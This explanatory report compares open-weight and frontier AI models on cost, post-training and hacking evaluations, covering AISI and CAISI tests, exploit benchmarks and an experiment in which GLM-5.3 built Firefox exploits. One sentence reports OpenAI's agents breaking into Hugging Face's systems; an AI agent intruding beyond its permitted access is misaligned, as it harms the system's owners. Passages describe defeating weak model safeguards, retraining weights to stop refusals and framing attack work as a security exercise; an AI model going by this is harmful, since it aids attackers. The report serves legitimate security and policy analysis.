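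About two months after GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 made a much larger jump, rising 7 points on the index to 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That tied it with K3, which has almost four times as many parameters. Moonshot reached that score mainly through scale, while Zhipu AI reached it through post-training. On GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis also runs, GLM-5.3 gained 261 Elo points, enough for graders to prefer its work to GLM-5.2's about 82 percent of the time.

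Part of the gain came from extra inference. Zhipu AI charged the same price per token for both models, but the average cost of an index task rose from $0.44 to $0.68, so GLM-5.3 must have used considerably more tokens.

This is good evidence that post-training can greatly improve a trailing developer's model without a bigger pre-training run, but it is weaker evidence that the developer is catching up. On DeepSWE, the gap to GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 26.5 points to 5.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a fixed target, and OpenAI was improving its own models in the meantime. Keeping the same base model also does not rule out distillation, which takes place in post-training. Lambert doubts that distillation was the main cause of the gains. Zhipu AI attributes them to "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute", and a laboratory cannot copy environments or the systems that run them from another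 model's answers. Lambert concedes that Chinese laboratories could make good use of newly published methods for extracting hidden reasoning from frontier models.

### Is post-training still cheap?

Some late changes to a model take very little compute compared with pre-training. Zhipu AI added DeepSeek's version of sparse attention to a nearly finished base model for GLM-5, using about 23 billion tokens of extra training, or 0.08 percent of the total. DeepSeek had used 944 billion tokens to do the same for its own model. The method cuts the computation for attention on long texts by a third to a half.

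Reinforcement learning also took little compute at first. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems. If we assume the average attempt took 10,000 tokens, the total is about 1.6 × 10²² operations, or half a percent of the pre-training compute. This counts two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it. Mowshowitz also points out that DeepSeek released R1 very early in the scaling of reinforcement learning, and he expects the company's shortage of compute to hurt it more from now on.

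Agent training needs much longer attempts. Zhipu AI's model card doesn't give the compute used for GLM-5.3, but a similar calculation indicates the scale. Take 20 million attempts, in line with Lambert and Brand's "tens of millions" for a large run, and the 75,000 tokens that GLM-5.3 writes per coding task:

20 million × 75,000 × 8 × 40 billion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

This is about 7 percent of GLM-5's pre-training compute, fifteen times the share in the R1-Zero example. It is enough to pre-train a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens six times. The actual chip time would be higher than this estimate implies, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, and because the estimate leaves out the files and tool results that the model processes.

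Building the environments also takes money and labour. One training task for GLM-5.3 placed the model in a machine-learning engineer's working environment and asked it to find what was slowing a training system down, fix the problem, and prove that the fix hadn't worsened the results. Zhipu AI needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some. A separate grader agent then checked that each task was solvable. Zhipu AI counted the grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

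Labs can also buy reinforcement learning environments. Lambert hears that American data companies are selling heavily to Chinese labs, possibly including the same environments that American frontier developers use, but he is very unsure how large this market is. Few published figures show what labs spend on reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how fast post-training costs are rising.

### What rising costs mean for each trailing party

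Post-training on this scale no longer does much to help a laboratory with a tenth of the frontier's compute overcome that gap, because a frontier developer can run ten times as many attempts. The smaller laboratory can respond by specialising. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol. The flagship GLM models also handle only text, which leaves more effort for coding. Specialising keeps the laboratory close to the frontier in the fields it chooses, but probably less close elsewhere.

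A team that adapts an open-weight model can't afford such a run, but it doesn't need to do one itself. Zhipu AI planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after launch, and anyone who downloads them gets the expensive post-training free. The team's own additions remain cheap mainly when the model is small or the task is narrow. Athanor's $12,000 paid for work on a four-billion-parameter model, and GLM-5.3 uses about ten times as much compute per token. Better-funded companies can add more. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2.

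Customers of a closed model pay for its post-training through the price. Zhipu AI charged roughly 40 percent more per token for GLM-5.1 than for GLM-5. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable and $15 from K3. Prompts and scaffolds still cost customers little to write, but each new round of post-training may leave less for them to add. Customers would then get most of the improvement by switching to the new model, which their competitors can do too.

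## Judging when trailing developers reach dangerous capability levels

The risk of misuse depends on when a trailing developer passes a fixed level of capability. As the worked example showed, an enhancement brings this date forward no matter how much the frontier developer gains from it.

A stable lead therefore delays misuse without preventing it. If open-weight models always follow the frontier by six months, anyone can download a model in July with capabilities that only a frontier developer had in January. Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time before many less wealthy groups can reproduce a new capability. Open weights shorten this period for individuals, who can download a model on the day a company publishes it.

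People can also keep enhancing a downloaded model. A model released just below a dangerous capability level may pass it a few months later, when someone writes a better scaffold.

Cybersecurity has the best public evidence on these questions, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets.

### What the hacking tests measure

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking skills. The paper tested each model on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner, and 8 called for an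 expert with at least ten years in the field.

AISI also uses longer exercises. In one, called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Models get ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

The table shows which closed models the open ones matched. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, did its own tests of GLM-5.2.

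| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | none (worse than Sonnet 4.5) | over 7 months |
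| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | several hacking benchmarks combined | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The newer range leaves out V4 Pro's result in The Last Ones, where it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been at the frontier in hacking. The 2025 figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing is real. The evidence on expert skills also comes from only eight tasks, although AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept up with the February models at all four levels of difficulty.

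However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities. Attackers would have good reason to make that effort.

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched also predate a large jump at the frontier. In April, some of the biggest advances in hacking that AISI had ever recorded came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected users. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert tasks on average and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Opus 4.7. AISI said it couldn't predict from its July results whether open models would make the same jump.

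### Kimi K3 in July

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best US models. On average, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models.

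The second test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit, an attack that uses the flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, 32.2 percent for K3 and 76.2 percent for the leading US models. K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the best US models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

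Two weeks before the K3 assessment, CAISI published a score of 57.2 for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. The newest closed models were about 19 points above Mythos Preview, the best model of April, while K3 was only 8 points above the best open model of June. The two reports may have used slightly different settings, since GLM-5.2 scored 3 points lower in the earlier one.

Other testers reached a similar view of K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. K3 made progress on a harder set of challenges but produced no verified solutions.

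The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general work. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer training on Claude's answers would collect few examples of hacking. This is plausible, but K3 would show the same gap if Moonshot had put less effort into security tasks. If distillation is the cause, closed models' safeguards slow rival developers as well as attackers.

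### First success and reliable success

Results on The Last Ones show how much the lag depends on what counts as reaching a level. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 soon followed with 2 of 10. K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, completed it in 1 of 10. Measured by first success, the lag was about three months, shorter than any in the table.

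The lag is different when measured by reliable success. By July, the best closed models were completing the exercise in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a second-hand account of an AISI update, reports that Mythos had reached 6 of 10 by 13 May. K3 was far from that rate two months later, so this lag already exceeded two months and was still growing. Its final length depends on when an open model first completes 6 of 10 attempts.

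Ten attempts are also too few to distinguish models of similar ability. A model with a true success rate of one in four would have about a 24 percent chance of completing the exercise at most once in ten attempts, and about a 47 percent chance of completing it at least three times. K3 and the April version of Mythos Preview could therefore have been equally good. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the difference between 1 and 7.

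The step from occasional to reliable success may be smaller than it looks. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that completed the whole chain 10 percent of the time would succeed at each step with probability

0.1^(1/32) = 93.1 percent

and one that completed it 60 percent of the time would need 98.4 percent. The failure rate per step would have to fall from 6.9 to 1.6 percent, less than a quarter of its original level. In reality the steps differ in difficulty and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, so a trailing developer might need one specific skill more than general reliability.

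Whether occasional success is enough for an attacker depends on what happens when an attempt fails. With a 10 percent success rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, and about a 90 percent chance in 22. AISI estimated that one full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so 22 runs would cost less than $2,000. Cheap retries make occasional success dangerous when the attacker is working on their own computer, but a failed attempt in somebody else's network may alert the owner.

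The exercise has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the attacker. AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own when a person directs it to and it already has access.

### GLM-5.3 and the next threshold

Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about three weeks after the K3 assessment. It reported that post-training alone had raised the model's ExploitBench score to 54.4, from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The K3 assessment also gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4, so the GLM-5.3 score is probably comparable with the others in that assessment. It is almost level with the score of Mythos Preview, which was then four months old.

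An open-weight model went from far below the April frontier in exploit development to about the same level without a new base model.

Sources disagree about how far behind this leaves open models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They mention a September assessment by CAISI that also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model in this field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that on the Cyber ECI, the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, GLM-5.3 scores where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Counted from GLM-5.3's release, that was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

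Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones, so the independent estimate deserves more weight as a measure of the overall lag. But the two claims are compatible, because a model can match Mythos Preview at building exploits and still trail it on a broader set of tests. An attacker may need only the ability to build exploits.

An experiment at Epoch AI supports the narrower claim. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the period between when a security fix is published and when users receive it. They gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

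Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, but the research behind the attacks cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. Spread over six releases, that is more than $16,000 per release. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, and their running costs fit that aim, but few such attackers could pay for the preparation. If somebody shared a working setup, others would pay only the running costs.

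GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about as much on it. They consider this only weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. The two results also show that the capability level needed depends on the target, so a single "dangerous level" is a simplification.

### Who can run the model

Someone can have a model's weights without having the hardware to run them. Even at four bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the 32 gigabytes of memory on a top consumer graphics card. CAISI used rented data-centre chips to run an eight-bit version of GLM-5.2, whose 744 billion parameters take up 744 gigabytes at that precision.

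Smaller versions reduce this barrier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu AI has published weights for a 320-billion-parameter model in the GLM-5.3 family. At four bits per parameter, the weights would need 160 gigabytes of memory, or five of those graphics cards, and the text being processed would need more. Smaller models usually lose some ability on long tasks, so results for the full GLM-5.3 may not apply to this one.

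In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models' performance within a year. Its collection of research on open-weight models contains no newer estimate. If the same lag held for hacking, a home computer could run a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. That date is uncertain because Epoch measured general performance, and long attacks require more than answering questions well.

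Most people don't need to own the hardware, because they can rent chips or pay a company that already hosts the model. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run would cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which almost anyone could afford.

The size of the strongest open models still leaves some room for control. As long as these models need a data centre, many users will reach them through hosting companies, which can watch for misuse much as a closed developer does. But they may not do so. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguard or refusal at any provider they used, including Zhipu AI. They had described the work as a security exercise, but say that their activity otherwise looked the same as a real attack.

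### Safeguards after the weights are out

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or block what people do with their private copies. The main remaining safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, and people who have the weights can often train it to stop refusing. Such retraining is a cheap change to a finished model, so the techniques that help trailing developers also help them remove safeguards.

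The safeguards on GLM models and K3 were weak even before anyone removed them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but none of ten exploit-development tasks that lacked an obviously malicious purpose. K3's safeguards didn't stop such work either. When Fasano and colleagues simulated attackers using simple techniques, GLM-5.3's safeguards failed between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

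Criminals had noticed the weakness by June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions are evidence of interest, but we can't infer much from them about how many attacks succeeded.

Chinese developers have since become more careful. Zhipu AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model with selected security partners. The delay gave those partners a chance to find problems, but many organisations need months to repair their systems.

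Moonshot tried to remove the hacking ability itself by taking cyber-related material out of both the training text and the practice environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 for a similar version without these measures, so filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. The model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, and nobody outside Moonshot had verified the results when the newspaper reported them. Ament and colleagues thought K3.1 Pro might even be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they studied.

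One likely reason for the modest effect is that a good programmer already has much of what hacking requires. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu AI presented GLM-5.3's security skills as "emergent", meaning they appeared alongside its other skills. A developer that wants to compete in coding may therefore find it hard to keep hacking skills out of its models. Filtering may still last longer than refusals, because a user who gets the model to stop refusing must also supply the missing training to recover the skill.

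Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, any open model is acceptable as long as a closed one is better at hacking. K3.1 Pro could meet this standard and still be good enough to attack poorly defended networks. A developer worried about misuse would have to ask what the model lets people do that they couldn't already do with what is freely available.

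### The lead as preparation time

The best argument for a frontier lead is that defenders can use the stronger models first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April after it received access, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

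In this case the head start lasted less than five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. Five months is long enough for a large software company to search its products for old flaws, but often too short for everyone else to install the fixes. *a year to fix security*, published on jyn.dev, argues that AI has made finding and fixing flaws fast, and that the hard part is now getting the fixes to users.

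The Firefox experiment shows a weakness that a longer lead wouldn't remove. A published fix reveals that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, so defenders who repair more flaws also give attackers more to study. Frontier models had already made this a concern, since Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an attack. A longer lead gives defenders more months to deal with old flaws before open models arrive, but it doesn't protect users from newly fixed flaws unless each update reaches them before somebody builds an attack.

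Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the wait before each release. These measures help however large the gap between open and closed models is. Mozilla fixed a separate flaw that GLM-5.3 had relied on in its most recent attacks, after the researchers reported it.

Open-weight models help defenders too, especially those without access to the best closed ones. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a criminal group, which can change tactics in a week.

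Both describe real organisations. A company with its own security engineers can use a new model almost immediately, while a hospital may depend on suppliers and be unable to shut down equipment for an update. The same lag therefore protects some defenders much better than others, and those it protects least are also the easiest targets for a model like K3.

### Dangers outside software

The cyber lags can't simply be applied to other fields, as AISI warns. In software, a model can often complete a whole task and test whether it worked. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the model's advice may be wrong in ways a beginner wouldn't notice. A trailing developer's model could match the frontier on written biology questions without giving its users much more practical ability.

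The published safeguard tests don't establish when trailing developers reach dangerous capability levels. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the information was accurate.

Compute may also be a poorer guide to danger in biology. Heim and Pilz note that a specialised model, such as one that predicts how viral proteins interact with a host, may be useful for weapons work without needing much training compute. A group far behind the frontier on every general measure could build such a model. Defence is probably harder too, because a vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before anyone receives it, whereas a company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day.
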